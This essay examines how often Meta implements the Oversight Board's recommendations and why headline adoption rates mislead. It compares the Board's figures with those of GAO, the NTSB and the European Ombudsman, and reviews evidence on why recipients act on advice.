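The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) appears to contain the Board's latest full breakdown, dated 18 August 2025. By then the Board had made 317 recommendations. The last column below shows the adoption rate if each category and all those above it counted as successes.

| Board's category | Number | Change since previous annual report | Cumulative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
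| Implementation demonstrated through published information | 60 | +15 | 19% |
| Partial implementation demonstrated through published information | 47 | +17 | 34% |
| Progress reported | 89 | +8 | 62% |
| Meta reports implementation or existing work, without published evidence | 47 | +5 | 77% |
| Declined after feasibility assessment | 12 | −3 | |
| Declined | 34 | +2 | |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | +10 | |

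The strict rate, which counts only demonstrated full implementation, is 19%. The progress-inclusive rate is 62%, or 77% if it includes work for which Meta has published no evidence. The Board's headline figure covers the same four categories as the 77% but is 74%, which the Board may have calculated from an earlier count. The categories in the table add up to 315 recommendations, not 317. The other two were probably awaiting Meta's first response, a category that the Board uses in its tracker but left out of this table.

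The 19% is a minimum, because some changes are difficult to prove in public. In 2021, for example, the Board recommended that Meta restore some guidance for moderators that the company had misplaced. Meta may well have done so, but a version of the Board's tracker from about spring 2023 lists this among the recommendations that Meta reported implementing without publishing evidence. If Meta had fully implemented all 47 recommendations in that category, the rate would be 34%. But the category also includes things Meta was already doing when the Board recommended them, and the NTSB would not count those as acceptable action.

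A rate based only on closed recommendations would leave out the 89 in progress and the 47 without published evidence. If "omitted or reframed" counts as a refusal, 179 closed recommendations remain, of which 60 (34%) were fully implemented and 107 (60%) were at least partially implemented.

The earlier rates can be reconstructed from the changes since the previous annual report. Demonstrated full implementation rose from 17% to 19%, and full and partial implementation together rose from 29% to 34%. The broadest rate, the headline figure, rose only from 76% to 77%. It already counts recommendations that Meta reports as in progress, so it stays the same when Meta finishes one. It therefore does not reflect some real improvement, nor does it show that the number of recommendations Meta omitted or reframed grew from 16 to 26.

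A few large opinions strongly affect all these rates. The Board's advisory opinion on cross-check, a system that gives some prominent users extra review before Meta removes their posts, accounts for 33 entries in the 2023 tracker. That is about a tenth of the recommendations the Board had made by August 2025.

### How "progress" became "implemented"

The Board's annual report described the 74% as recommendations that were implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. Four months later, the summary of its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, stated without these qualifications that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations.

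For that to be true, Meta would have had to implement at least 225 recommendations. In August the Board had evidence of 60 full and 47 partial implementations, so the total would have had to more than double in four months. The Board much more likely updated the figure that also counts progress and described it badly. Social Media Today and, in 2026, MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* accurately repeated the report's claim.

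Meta had also reported a figure of 75% three years earlier. In a quarterly update, Meta (2022) stated that it had committed to implementing, or was exploring whether it could implement, 75% of the 130 recommendations made by autumn 2022. That figure is closer to an acceptance rate than an implementation rate, and a generous one, because it includes recommendations that Meta had only agreed to study. It does not show that implementation has stayed at about three-quarters since then.

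### What Meta was still working on

In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta gave updates on 89 recommendations, grouped by subject and status.

| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 | 89 |

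The 21 completed recommendations are 24% of the 89 that Meta was still tracking in that half-year. This is not an adoption rate, because it leaves out the other 237 recommendations. Meta had presumably closed most of those earlier, some because it had implemented them and others because it had refused them.

Recommendations listed as "complete" were often only partly implemented. Meta's commitment was "Implementing in Part" for all eight completed transparency recommendations. One of them, from the Board's 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, called for figures on restricted accounts and pages, broken down by region and country. Meta closed it by pointing to its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which cover account restrictions in EU member states and the reasons for them. Users elsewhere would learn little about their own countries from these reports.

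Meta published its report on the first half of 2025 in August of that year, but no equivalent for the first half of 2026 seems to have appeared by early December. Its more up-to-date public table shows that Meta responded to another 24 recommendations between 1 January and 7 August 2026, which would bring the total to about 350. It rejected only two outright and promised to implement only four in full. It promised to implement 11 in part, said it already followed four others, and was assessing the remaining three.

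The table also shows that an assessment can last at least eight months. Meta responded to 17 recommendations between 25 July and 2 December 2025. On 7 August 2026, it was still assessing the feasibility of ten of them, all of which it listed as "In Progress". Meta can still refuse a recommendation after such an assessment, as it had done with 12 by the Board's August 2025 count.

Meta closed other recommendations faster. It marked at least seven complete between the 5 June 2026 and August versions of its *Oversight Board recommendations*, though it had agreed to implement only two of them in full. One of the other five was to invest in stronger tools for detecting AI-generated audio, video and images. Meta first responded to that recommendation in May and had closed it by August, although the need for better detection almost certainly remained.

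Reported progress sometimes leads to the change the Board wanted. In its 2023 tracker, the Board listed as "progress reported" its request that Meta let users explain, when appealing a removal, that a post was satire or condemned hatred. Meta introduced the option later that year. The same happened with a proposed exception for posts that raise awareness of sexual harassment. It would therefore be wrong to count all 89 recommendations in that category as failures, or to count them all as implemented.

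### Government requests about health misinformation

In its 2023 advisory opinion on COVID-19 misinformation, the Board recommended that Meta report how often governments asked it to review posts under its rules on health misinformation. It wanted the number of requests from each country and government agency, and how many Meta had approved and rejected. The Board would consider the recommendation implemented when Meta published a separate section on these requests in its Community Standards Enforcement Report, which covers how Meta enforces its rules for users.

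Meta marked the recommendation complete in the second half of 2025, with its commitment listed as "Implementing in Part". It said that it removes posts that break its rules regardless of who reports them, and pointed to its enforcement report, its report on posts restricted under local law and its case studies of government requests. Meta acknowledged that these do not identify every government request related to misinformation. It did not mention a separate section, so it had not shown that it met the test.

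The existing reports probably miss the cases the Board asked about. When Meta receives a complaint that a post is illegal, it first checks whether the post breaks Meta's own rules and, if so, removes it everywhere. Only posts that don't break those rules can be counted in the figures on local law. Suppose a health ministry asks Meta to remove a post about vaccines, and Meta agrees that the post is harmful misinformation. The enforcement report would count the removal without showing that a government had requested it.

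Meta also closed a group of three earlier recommendations on government requests, which were not limited to health, and had more progress to report on these. Its EU reports give the number of requests from member states to act on posts that allegedly break local law or Meta's rules, by country and type of violation. It publishes a separate report on requests from Türkiye. These reports are a useful partial implementation, but the Board had not limited its request to those countries. Meta wrote that it had made these disclosures "where feasible and mandated", which suggests that legal requirements influenced them at least as much as the Board did.

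### The researcher survey that Meta did not report

Researchers and journalists used to track the spread of posts on Facebook and Instagram with CrowdTangle. Meta replaced it with the Meta Content Library, and the Board recommended ensuring that the new tool was at least as good. To measure this, the Board asked for a survey of a representative sample of users, in which at least 75% would have to say that they could reasonably continue, reproduce or start public-interest research with the Library. Meta was to share the first results with the Board by the end of March 2025.

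Meta also closed this recommendation as partly implemented. It had talked to users of the Library, including the Board, and had added new kinds of data, such as comments and posts in groups and events, partly because of their feedback. It had also published a log of changes to the tool. These are sensible improvements, but Meta reported no survey result. The survey was meant to show whether the Library is an adequate replacement or whether most researchers find it much worse.

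In a related recommendation, the Board asked Meta to give former CrowdTangle users access to the Library within three weeks of applying. It wanted a complete list of those users and evidence that at least 75% had received access in time. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, and closed the recommendation after launching a new application system. Privacy is a reasonable objection to sharing names, but it does not explain why Meta gave no figure for the share of applicants who had waited less than three weeks.

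Meta labelled its implementation as partial in all these cases, and the appendix shows what it did. However, someone who counts the word "Complete" without checking the label beside it could mistake partial implementation for full implementation. The appendix does not show how the Board will grade the same recommendations. The Board could reasonably credit several of them as partially implemented on the evidence Meta gave.

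Some of Meta's reasons for stopping short are practical: it prefers to use reports it already publishes, and it has to fit new disclosures around different regulators' requirements. The Board accepts that some recommendations take a long time because they are complex and require several teams to coordinate. Partial implementation can also be sensible if the Board has asked for one useful change and another that would cost too much. But "Implementing in Part" covers anything from nearly all of a recommendation to a loosely related project, and neither Meta nor the Board publishes a measure of how much of each recommendation Meta has carried out.

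### Changes that users could notice

The Board has better evidence than many advisers do that its advice has an effect. In a case about protests in Iran, it argued that Meta should allow the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" but which protesters were using to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta agreed, and Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29%, measured across the same pages, groups and accounts before and after the change.

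The Board also persuaded Meta to relax its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr". Meta had been removing posts that used the word for people it had designated as dangerous, and the word led to more removals than any other. After the change, the Board's own data team found that, among posts with more than 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word was 19.5% higher in October 2024 to April 2025 than in March to August 2024. News events could account for some of the rise, since use of the word varies over time.

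In early 2025 Meta began letting users avoid a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing a short lesson on the rules. The Board had been asking for alternatives to penalties since its first advisory opinion. In three months nearly 3 million people started the lesson and more than 80% finished it, so roughly 2.4 million avoided a penalty. The share of eligible users who took part is less clear, because the sources describe the same figures differently. The Board says 7.1 million Facebook users and 730,000 Instagram users chose to view the notice about the lesson, but *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) gives these as the numbers of users who were eligible.

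Other figures measure how much people used a feature but not how much difference it made. In 29 days of October 2024, Facebook users saw more than 360 million pieces of content with the AI labels that the Board had recommended, and clicked on the labels of about 6 million. On Instagram, users clicked on the labels of 13 million out of 330 million. A label can inform people who never click on it, so these figures are weak evidence of whether users became harder to deceive. Meta also received more than 7 million appeals against removals under the hate speech rules in February 2024. About 80% of those appealing used the new option to explain their post, but the Board does not report how many more of them won as a result.

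The Board depends on Meta for much of this evidence. Meta's *Tracking impact* describes most of the assessments as analyses of the company's internal data. The Board checks some changes independently with the Meta Content Library, as it did for "shaheed". The Board therefore has its own interest in whether the Library works well, which the missing survey was meant to establish.

### The policy changes of January 2025

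On 7 January 2025 Meta ended fact-checking in the United States, stopped proactively scanning its platforms for less severe violations, and focused its automated systems on material such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta also lifted restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on referring to women as "household objects or property". Zuckerberg blamed the old approach for too many mistakes and too much censorship, but Meta gave no data on error rates.

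Some of these changes were in line with what the Board had wanted. It had complained for years that Meta removed too many legitimate posts, and the lessons for first-time offenders began in the same month. But the changes also weakened the basis of some earlier commitments. In 2021, for instance, the Board had asked Meta to prioritise fact-checking health misinformation shared by public authorities, and the Board's 2023 tracker lists this as something Meta reported doing. After January 2025, Meta could still do this abroad, but it no longer had a fact-checking programme in the United States.

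The adoption rates do not reflect this. The Board's broadest rate rose from 76% to 77% over a period that included the January changes. Neither grading system has a category for a measure that Meta adopted and later withdrew, or for one that a policy change has made pointless. The NTSB could classify the latter as "No Longer Applicable". Meta stops giving updates once it marks a recommendation complete, so a later reversal could easily go unrecorded.

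Even the Board may not know whether an old measure is still in place. After a 2021 case about protests in Russia, Meta introduced a prompt that let people reconsider a post before publishing it. The Board later recommended a comparable feature "if this intervention is no longer in effect". In February 2026, Meta agreed to implement that recommendation fully, and it had marked it complete by August.

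In April 2025 the Board made 17 recommendations related to the January changes. Among other things, it asked Meta to assess how the new hate speech rules might harm LGBTQ people, take steps to reduce the risks, and report publicly on the results. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from those rules. Meta responded in June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of both, and its answer had not changed by August 2026. Deleting a word doesn't require substantial research, as the first request does, so "Assessing Feasibility" for the second request probably means that Meta is unwilling to decide or does not want to refuse openly.

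Meta gave the same answer when the Board asked it to compare Community Notes with fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume. At the end of 2025 it was still assessing whether it could make the comparison. By then it had asked the Board for advice on expanding Community Notes to other countries. In March 2026 the Board warned that a blanket rollout could cause harm in conflict zones, under repressive governments and before elections (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). It wanted Meta to meet certain conditions first. The Board did not assess the decision to end fact-checking in the United States (MLex, 2026, *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation*). In June Meta agreed to implement part of the Board's advice on weighing the risks of a rollout.

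### Critics and defenders of the record

The Board's co-chairs defended their figures in the 2024 annual report by saying that their method is independent and requires Meta to prove implementation. That requirement applies to the two highest categories, which make up only 107 of the 243 recommendations counted in the broadest rate. The co-chairs also wrote that Meta accepted and implemented many more recommendations than it turned down in every quarter of 2024. Consistent with this, demonstrated full and partial implementations rose by 32 between the two annual reports, while recommendations declined, omitted or reframed rose by nine.

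Meta's defence relies more on examples than on percentages. In her report on the first half of 2025, Turner wrote that the teams that run cross-check had asked the Board how to extend it to more users. As a result, Meta, among other things, invested more in a system that sends sensitive posts to several reviewers. The Board gave this advice informally, so an adoption rate based on published recommendations would probably miss it.

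Outside critics have mostly argued about the Board's importance rather than its figures. After the January 2025 changes, Ben Wyskida of the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a campaign group, called on the members to resign together. In Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025), he argued that Meta had sidelined and ignored them and that the experiment had failed. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek gave the Board more credit in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), finding that it had become meaningfully independent of Meta, shed light on the company's hidden processes and brought about real reforms. But she doubted that it could give Meta's rules the legitimacy its founders had hoped for.

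The Board concedes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like", and that no other social media company has followed Meta's example. The Board's record supports both Douek's praise and part of Wyskida's complaint. Meta has often changed notices, appeals and particular rules on the Board's advice. But it made its largest change of direction in years without waiting for that advice, and more than a year later it had still not decided what to do about some of the Board's main objections.

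## Whether the rates can be compared

The Oversight Board's 75% for Meta looks similar to GAO's 77% and the NTSB's 82%, and is higher than the European Ombudsman's 72%. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has committed to implement or consider implementing 80% of the Board's recommendations. The table shows how differently the five rates are defined.

| Source of the rate | Headline rate | What it counts | Who grades | Time window | Open cases | Partial implementation |
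|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 82% | Closed recommendations that recipients implemented | NTSB | All closures since 1967, with no deadline | Left out | No credit unless the action meets the objective |
| GAO | 77% | Fiscal year 2020 recommendations that agencies implemented | GAO | Five years | Count as failures | No credit |
| European Ombudsman | 72% | Favourable replies to solutions, suggestions and recommendations | Ombudsman's staff | Cases closed in 2024 | Left out, at least in the 2023 data | Depends on whether staff judge the reply positive |
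| Oversight Board | 75% | Implementation, progress and work Meta says it already does | Committee of Board members | All recommendations since 2021, with no deadline | Count as successes if Meta reports progress | Full credit |
| Meta | 80% | Commitments to implement a recommendation or study whether to | Meta | All 326 recommendations answered by the end of 2025 | Count as successes | Full credit, apparently |

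### Lower and upper bounds

Two further rates, a lower and an upper bound, make the comparison fairer. The lower bound is the share of all the adviser's recommendations that have been shown to be fully implemented. The upper bound counts every recommendation the recipient has not refused.

| Adviser | Lower bound | Upper bound | Missing number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 77% | Between 77% and 100% | 2020 recommendations closed as not implemented |
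| NTSB | About 68% | About 85% | Total issued, counted once per recipient |
| European Ombudsman | Unknown | At least 72% | Accepted proposals that institutions carried out, and outright refusals |
| Oversight Board | 19% | 77% | None |

GAO's headline rate is a lower bound because it leaves out partial implementation, and GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* calls it conservative for that reason. By October 2008, GAO had closed about 10% of its 2001–2007 defence recommendations as not implemented. A similar share for 2020 would put the upper bound at roughly 90%.

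The NTSB's bounds are estimates from rounded figures. If recipients implemented 82% of 13,000 closed recommendations, they implemented about 10,700 of the 15,700 the agency has issued, which gives a lower bound of 68%. Counting the other 18% of closures as refusals gives an upper bound of 85%, or 84% after also subtracting the 197 open disagreements with the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard. The lower bound could be too high, because the NTSB may have counted closures once per recipient but each issued recommendation only once.

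The lower bound could also be too low. The NTSB's totals imply about 2,700 open recommendations, but ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations*, a trade magazine article from about 2019, gives an average of 1,200. Perhaps the 13,000 leaves out recommendations that the NTSB withdrew or replaced. If the count included only the 13,000 plus 1,200 open recommendations, the lower bound would be 75%.

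Institutions replied favourably to 70 of the European Ombudsman's 97 proposals (72%), but this figure doesn't measure how many promises they kept. The other 27 replies may not all have been refusals, so the maximum adoption rate could be above 72%.

Meta's implementation rate, which appears similar to the rates for GAO and the NTSB, is much lower than both at the lower bound. The Oversight Board had evidence of full implementation for 60 of the 315 recommendations in its August 2025 breakdown. Adding the 47 partial implementations and the 47 that Meta reported without published evidence gives 154, or 49%, which is still well below both. Meta would match GAO's 77% only if it had fully implemented every recommendation it had not declined, omitted or reframed.

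However, the gap between 19% and 77% exaggerates the difference because the Board's recommendations were newer. The oldest dated from January 2021, so Meta had at most about four and a half years to act. GAO's figures for the Department of Defense as of October 2008 are a closer match, at 82% for recommendations from fiscal year 2004, 47% for 2005 and 12% for 2007. If the 2006 figure was between those for 2005 and 2007, the average for the four years was between 38% and 47%.

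The Board also requires published proof, while GAO can check inside agencies. If the Board fully credited the work Meta reported without such proof, Meta's rate would be 34%, not far below the Pentagon's rate for recommendations of a similar age.

But time alone probably won't bring Meta up to 77%, because it often promises less than the Board asked for. Of the 24 recommendations Meta answered between January and early August 2026, it promised to implement four (17%) in full. The rate would reach 46% if Meta also fully implemented the three it was still assessing and the Board agreed that Meta was already following four others. Meta could do more than it promised on the rest, but it had already marked two of the partial commitments complete. The formula behind Meta's 80% would give 75% for the same 24 answers.

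Meta's upper bound looks similar to the others'. It is 77% if the 26 recommendations Meta omitted or reframed count as refusals, and 85%, the same as the NTSB's, if they don't. This similarity is weak evidence of cooperation, since a recipient can avoid refusing a recommendation by studying it indefinitely.

The rates are also hard to compare because the NTSB has sent recommendations to more than 2,470 recipients, and the more receptive ones raise its average, while the Oversight Board sends its recommendations only to Meta. It might be better to compare Meta with the FAA alone. The analysis by Featherston and colleagues suggests that the FAA implemented at most about 62% of the recommendations it received over some 25 years, so its true rate could be closer to Meta's.

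### Cautious drafting

An adviser can raise its adoption rate by asking for less. GAO, which has a target of 80%, tries to make recommendations that are specific, feasible and cost-effective, and it addresses them to officials with the authority to act. Ideas it rejects on these grounds are not counted. The NTSB does not weigh costs against benefits, so GAO should have a higher adoption rate even if the two agencies' recipients are equally willing to act.

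It is difficult to measure how much advisers hold back, because recommendations that were never made usually leave no record. The best indirect evidence is Benton and Russell's finding that parliamentary committees succeeded more often with small requests. A committee could therefore have improved its success rate by making only small requests, but it would have given up the ambitious recommendations that succeeded, about a third of those it made.

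Meta (2022) reported that the Oversight Board had rated the company's responses to its latest recommendations as almost entirely comprehensive, and attributed the improvement to sharing more information with the Board. The Board may have learned what Meta's systems could do and written better recommendations, or learned what Meta would refuse and stopped asking for it. Later figures give little sign that the Board stopped asking, since the number of recommendations that Meta omitted or reframed rose by ten between the Board's last two annual reports.

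Clearer drafting can also raise the adoption rate without making the advice less ambitious. In some early cases Meta misunderstood what the Board wanted and responded to a related point instead. A precise request, with a way to check that it has been met, prevents this and makes it harder for the recipient to claim credit for doing something else.

A feasible recommendation can still be ambitious. In 2021 GAO reported that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had weak defences against fraud in its pandemic disaster loans, and recommended an oversight plan. The SBA added automated screening and checks against tax records. GAO credits these controls with saving $16.6 billion by stopping loans to ineligible or fraudulent applicants, more than a quarter of the $62.7 billion in financial benefits it recorded for fiscal year 2025. The NTSB has 197 open disagreements with federal bodies, so it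 does not limit itself to recommendations they will accept.

### Prior intention

A recipient may accept advice because it had already decided to do the same thing. The Oversight Board, unusually, has a category that covers some of these cases. In August 2025 this category, which includes work that Meta says it already does, held 47 of the 315 recommendations (15%). Excluding those 47 entirely raises the lower bound from 19% to 22% and reduces the upper bound from 77% to 73%, so prior practice explains little of the gap between Meta's two bounds.

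The category is a poor measure of prior intention, though. It also includes changes Meta may have made because of the Board but did not document publicly, and it leaves out plans Meta had made but not yet carried out, which would count as ordinary implementation once Meta published the results.

Some recommendations are also so general that a company can easily say it already follows them. In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension, the Oversight Board told Facebook to resist government pressure to silence political opponents, and to act quickly when influential users' posts posed a high risk of imminent harm. The Board's 2023 tracker lists both as recommendations the company says it already follows, along with seven of the other 16 from that decision.

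GAO applies a stricter test to benefits than to implementation. Before staff can claim a benefit, they must document a cause-and-effect relationship between it and GAO's work. A recommendation counts toward the 77% as long as the agency did what GAO recommended, so that figure may include changes the agency would have made anyway, and GAO does not say how many.

A recommendation can make a recipient's existing plans harder to abandon, as may have happened with the FAA's helicopter restrictions near Washington's airport. Adoption rates also leave out influence that comes before a formal recommendation or without one. GAO attributes $4 billion of its 2025 benefits to its assessment of a classified defence programme, which it delivered in oral briefings. The NTSB's rate excludes its 356 safety actions in 2025, although some of those may have begun independently of an investigation. Correcting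 for what recipients already intended to do would lower these advisers' rates, but a full account of their influence would also have to count changes like these.

### Unequal importance

Adoption rates usually give every recommendation the same weight. After protests in Colombia, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta add examples and link its short explanation of the newsworthiness allowance, an exception for posts in the public interest, to a longer one. The Board's tracker lists this as fully implemented. In the Trump decision, the Board asked for an open review of how Facebook might have contributed to the false story of electoral fraud and the tensions that led to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It rated Meta's response "not comprehensive" and found no published evidence of implementation. The review mattered much more, but the Board's broadest rate counts both recommendations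 equally as successes, and its strict rate counts only the first.

Meta has also implemented larger requests. The Board credits it with fully implementing a recommendation to have an independent body examine whether its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew was biased. Such a review could affect many more users than a new link, but both count the same in the rate.

Weighting recommendations by importance would address this, but whoever chose the weights could skew the rate. An adviser could give more weight to the recommendations that succeeded, and a recipient could favor the ones it found easy. A simpler option is to publish a separate rate for important recommendations, which the adviser would have to choose before it knows the result. The European Ombudsman publishes something close to this, the 67% acceptance rate for cases of public importance.

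Adding up separate weights is also misleading when recommendations depend on one another. Homendy said that all 50 recommendations from the Washington midair collision were necessary to prevent another one. If she is right, implementing 45 of them would produce an adoption rate of 90% without removing the danger. More likely, some would reduce the risk on their own and others would work only in combination, but the percentage adopted doesn't show which kind were implemented.

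### How 50% can achieve more than 90%

Suppose two advisers each make ten recommendations to similar railways. The first adviser recommends ten small repairs, each of which would prevent one injury a year. The railway makes nine of them, including four it had already planned. The adoption rate is 90%, but the advice prevents only five injuries a year.

The second adviser asks for eight small repairs of the same kind and two major changes, such as automatic brakes, that would each prevent 20 injuries a year. Its railway had not planned any of these. The railway makes four of the repairs and one of the major changes, so the adoption rate is 50% and the advice prevents 24 injuries a year. If the railway had made five repairs and refused both major changes, the rate would still have been 50%, but the advice would have prevented only five injuries a year.

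The first adviser could prevent more injuries by also requesting automatic brakes, even if the railway had only a 10% chance of agreeing. On average, that request would prevent two more injuries a year (10% of 20), raising the total prevented from five to seven, but it would lower the adviser's expected adoption rate from 90% to about 83%.

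## What makes recipients follow through

Much of the evidence on why recipients act is correlational and can be badly misleading. Between 2014 and 2017, GAO made 1,122 recommendations to the Department of Defense and marked 68 of them as high priority. FEDweek reported that the department implemented 41% of the recommendations overall but only 26% of the priority ones. The priority rate was lower because that group had a larger share of difficult recommendations, surely not because GAO's extra attention made the department less willing to act.

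Surveys have a different weakness, because the same person usually reports both the cause and the effect. *Supreme Audit Institutions in a High‐impact Context* (Johnsen, Reichborn-Kjennerud and colleagues, 2019) asked civil servants in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden about audits of their own organisations and ran regressions on the pooled answers. The auditors' legitimacy, the quality of the audit and the consequences of media attention all helped predict how much good the officials thought the audit had done. But an official who liked an audit for any reason would probably rate both its quality and its results highly, even if the quality had not affected the results. Samples can also be small. The Belgian survey *Impact of performance audit on the Administration* received 47 usable replies from 148 officials.

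### A duty to reply

A duty to respond prevents an organisation from refusing a recommendation by doing nothing, because somebody has to read it, decide by a certain date and give written reasons.

The best evidence on duties to respond comes from the Australian state of Victoria. Since November 2009 public bodies there have had three months to answer a coroner's recommendation, and the coroners' court publishes the answers online. *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?* (Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) surveyed organisations that received recommendations in the first 33 months. Ninety of 153 took part, and between them they had received 164 recommendations. They had accepted and implemented 37% and rejected 27%. In the other 36% of cases they had already taken the action for other reasons. The 37% overstates implementation, because in nine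 of those 60 cases the organisation was still working out exactly what to do.

It is hard to tell how much the duty contributed. Other researchers found that, before it existed, organisations in Victoria accepted 39% of coroners' recommendations at least in part. Sutherland and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures, since the earlier researchers could not classify 34% of the Victorian responses. In Queensland, which had no general response duty, a 2006 review found that public agencies had fully or partly implemented 68% of recommendations, including action they took before the recommendation arrived. On that broader definition, Victoria's rate would be 73%. This comparison is rough because the recipients and methods differed, but it shows no sign that the duty had a large effect.

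For 52% of the recommendations they implemented, recipients said that knowing a reply was compulsory and public was an important reason. They cited their reputation for 62% and preventing death or injury for 93%. People like to report good motives, so the duty to reply may have mattered more than they said.

The survey probably makes Victoria's organisations look more cooperative than they were. It left out any that had never answered the coroner, and three organisations that had received recommendations in 34 of the 146 cases declined to take part. A duty to reply does little if nobody enforces it, as the missing replies to English coroners suggest, or if "we are assessing this" counts as a reply, as it does for Meta.

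### Tracking by someone other than the recipient

An adviser that follows up makes it harder for a recipient to forget a promise or report unfinished work as complete. In *Determinants of auditee adoption of audit recommendations*, Kwamena Aikins (2012) surveyed the heads of internal audit in US local governments. Managers adopted more recommendations where auditors tracked them and did follow-up audits. But adoption also rose with the auditors' professional qualifications, diligence and relations with the managers they audited. An office that tracks its recommendations is probably better run in other ways too, and these auditors were reporting on the success of their own work.

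Checking whether recipients follow through also affects the adoption rates that researchers use to judge whether checking works. INTOSAI Journal's *Boost the Impact of Your Performance Audits* notes that rates based on recipients' own reports may be inflated. An auditor that starts verifying those reports could therefore see its recorded adoption rate fall even as recipients begin to act on more recommendations.

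Medicine has more research on a similar method, called audit and feedback, in which someone measures how well clinicians follow recommended practice and tells them the result. *Methods used to design audit and feedback interventions to change clinical practice* cites a typical improvement of 2.7 percentage points, with the middle half of results between zero and 8.6. Ministries may respond differently from clinicians, but the figure is a reason to doubt that measuring and reporting alone will achieve much.

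Advocates of public tracking expect more from it. Wray argued in *Implementing Solutions*, testimony to a US Senate committee, that making audit recommendations more visible would lead agencies to treat them with greater urgency. This is the informed opinion of someone who had worked at GAO for 30 years, but the testimony doesn't test it.

### A third party that can compel

Someone with more power than the adviser can turn advice into an order. A legislature can pass a law or cut a budget, a court can strike down a badly reasoned refusal, and an insurer can withhold cover. A regulator can act fastest. In 2018 the NTSB urged the FAA to prohibit commercial passenger flights with open doors unless passengers could quickly release their harnesses. The FAA did so three days later, according to *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025). Operators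 then had to comply with what had been only the NTSB's advice to the FAA.

Pressure that stops short of an order seems to achieve less. In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill (2025) studied hearings in the US Congress, which can follow up with new laws or smaller budgets. They measured improper payments, meaning money an agency should not have paid or paid in the wrong amount, between fiscal years 2000 and 2021. They compared agencies whose officials Congress had called to testify on the subject with agencies whose officials it had not.

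After a hearing, an agency's improper payment rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In an analysis of individual programmes, the fall was about 0.17 points. These changes are small compared with the average rate, which rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. Rates rose in the year of the hearing, probably because officials looked harder for mistakes.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. When Ban and Hill assumed a single lasting drop in an agency's improper payment rate after a hearing, they estimated it at 1.5 points, or a quarter of the 2021 average. When they used a method that avoids comparing agencies with others that had already had a hearing, they found no substantial effect, though with a wide margin of error. Congress also does not choose its witnesses at random, although earlier changes in an agency's improper payment rate did not predict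 whether it would be called. A drop in improper payments also does not show that agencies implemented more recommendations.

### Cost and technical difficulty

Recipients refuse recommendations they think they cannot carry out or afford. When the Victorian organisations rejected a recommendation, the important reason they cited most often was that it was not logistically viable (18 of 45). Sixteen cited irrelevance to their work, and 11 cited expense. The recommendations they carried out were mostly cheap. Of the organisations that had acted, 57% put the cost below $50,000, and only one put it above $1 million.

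Cost also matters to recipients that have weighed the evidence carefully. In 2016, GAO recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tighten its controls on certain radioactive materials. According to GAO's *NRC Priority Recommendations*, the commission's staff advised against the recommendations because the data on threats, vulnerability and consequences did not justify the cost.

When recipients say they rejected a recommendation because of its cost, that may not be the real reason, since expense is a more respectable reason than indifference. Sutherland and colleagues did not check the organisations' claims. But outside researchers, including Benton and Russell in their work on parliamentary committees' recommendations, have found the same preference for modest changes.

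### Specific wording and a test of completion

An official who receives a precise request knows what to do and when the job is finished, but vague wording was rarely the reason for refusal in Victoria. Recipients said they understood 93% of the recommendations, and they cited lack of clarity for only three of the 45 they rejected.

Wording may matter more for recommendations that officials accept and then neglect. In Kosovo, municipalities took no action on 33% of the 586 audit recommendations they received in 2018. *Strengthening government performance and accountability*, by the behavioural science organisation ideas42, proposes clearer language, a named person responsible for each recommendation, reminders, and public recognition for those who complete them. ideas42 describes these as preliminary ideas that still need testing.

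Roggow's study is the most detailed look at the language of the NTSB's recommendations and the letters that follow them. Roggow sorted all 187 aviation recommendations from 2015 to 2019 by the kind of remedy they proposed, and used software to score the words in the letters as positive or negative. By 31 January 2025, the NTSB had closed 80 as acceptable and 29 as unacceptable. It had closed another nine because it had reconsidered them or they no longer applied, and 69 were still open. After five to ten years, then, 43% of all the recommendations had been closed as acceptable, or 73% of those closed as either acceptable or unacceptable. Both rates are well below the NTSB's all-time 82%, perhaps because 70% of these recommendations went to the FAA.

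Recommendations about management, staffing or regulation made up 62% of those the NTSB closed as unacceptable and 46% of those it closed as acceptable. With so few cases, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, it would reflect what the NTSB asked for more than how it phrased the request.

The letters about recommendations with unacceptable responses contained roughly twice as much very negative language as the others. The NTSB probably wrote harshly because the recipients had already refused, so the difference does not show that harsh letters put recipients off. Roggow suggests that the NTSB could copy the phrasing that has won acceptance, but he coded the recommendations alone, ran no statistical tests and did not compare different wordings of the same request. An adviser could run that comparison. For example, when the NTSB wrote to the owners of 68 bridges,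 it could have sent half of them, chosen at random, a version with a specific deadline and a checklist.

Recipients don't always carry out a recommendation, even when it clearly defines what counts as completing it. Meta never reported the survey of researchers that the Oversight Board had asked for, but the clear definition made the omission easy to see.

### Early agreement with the recipient

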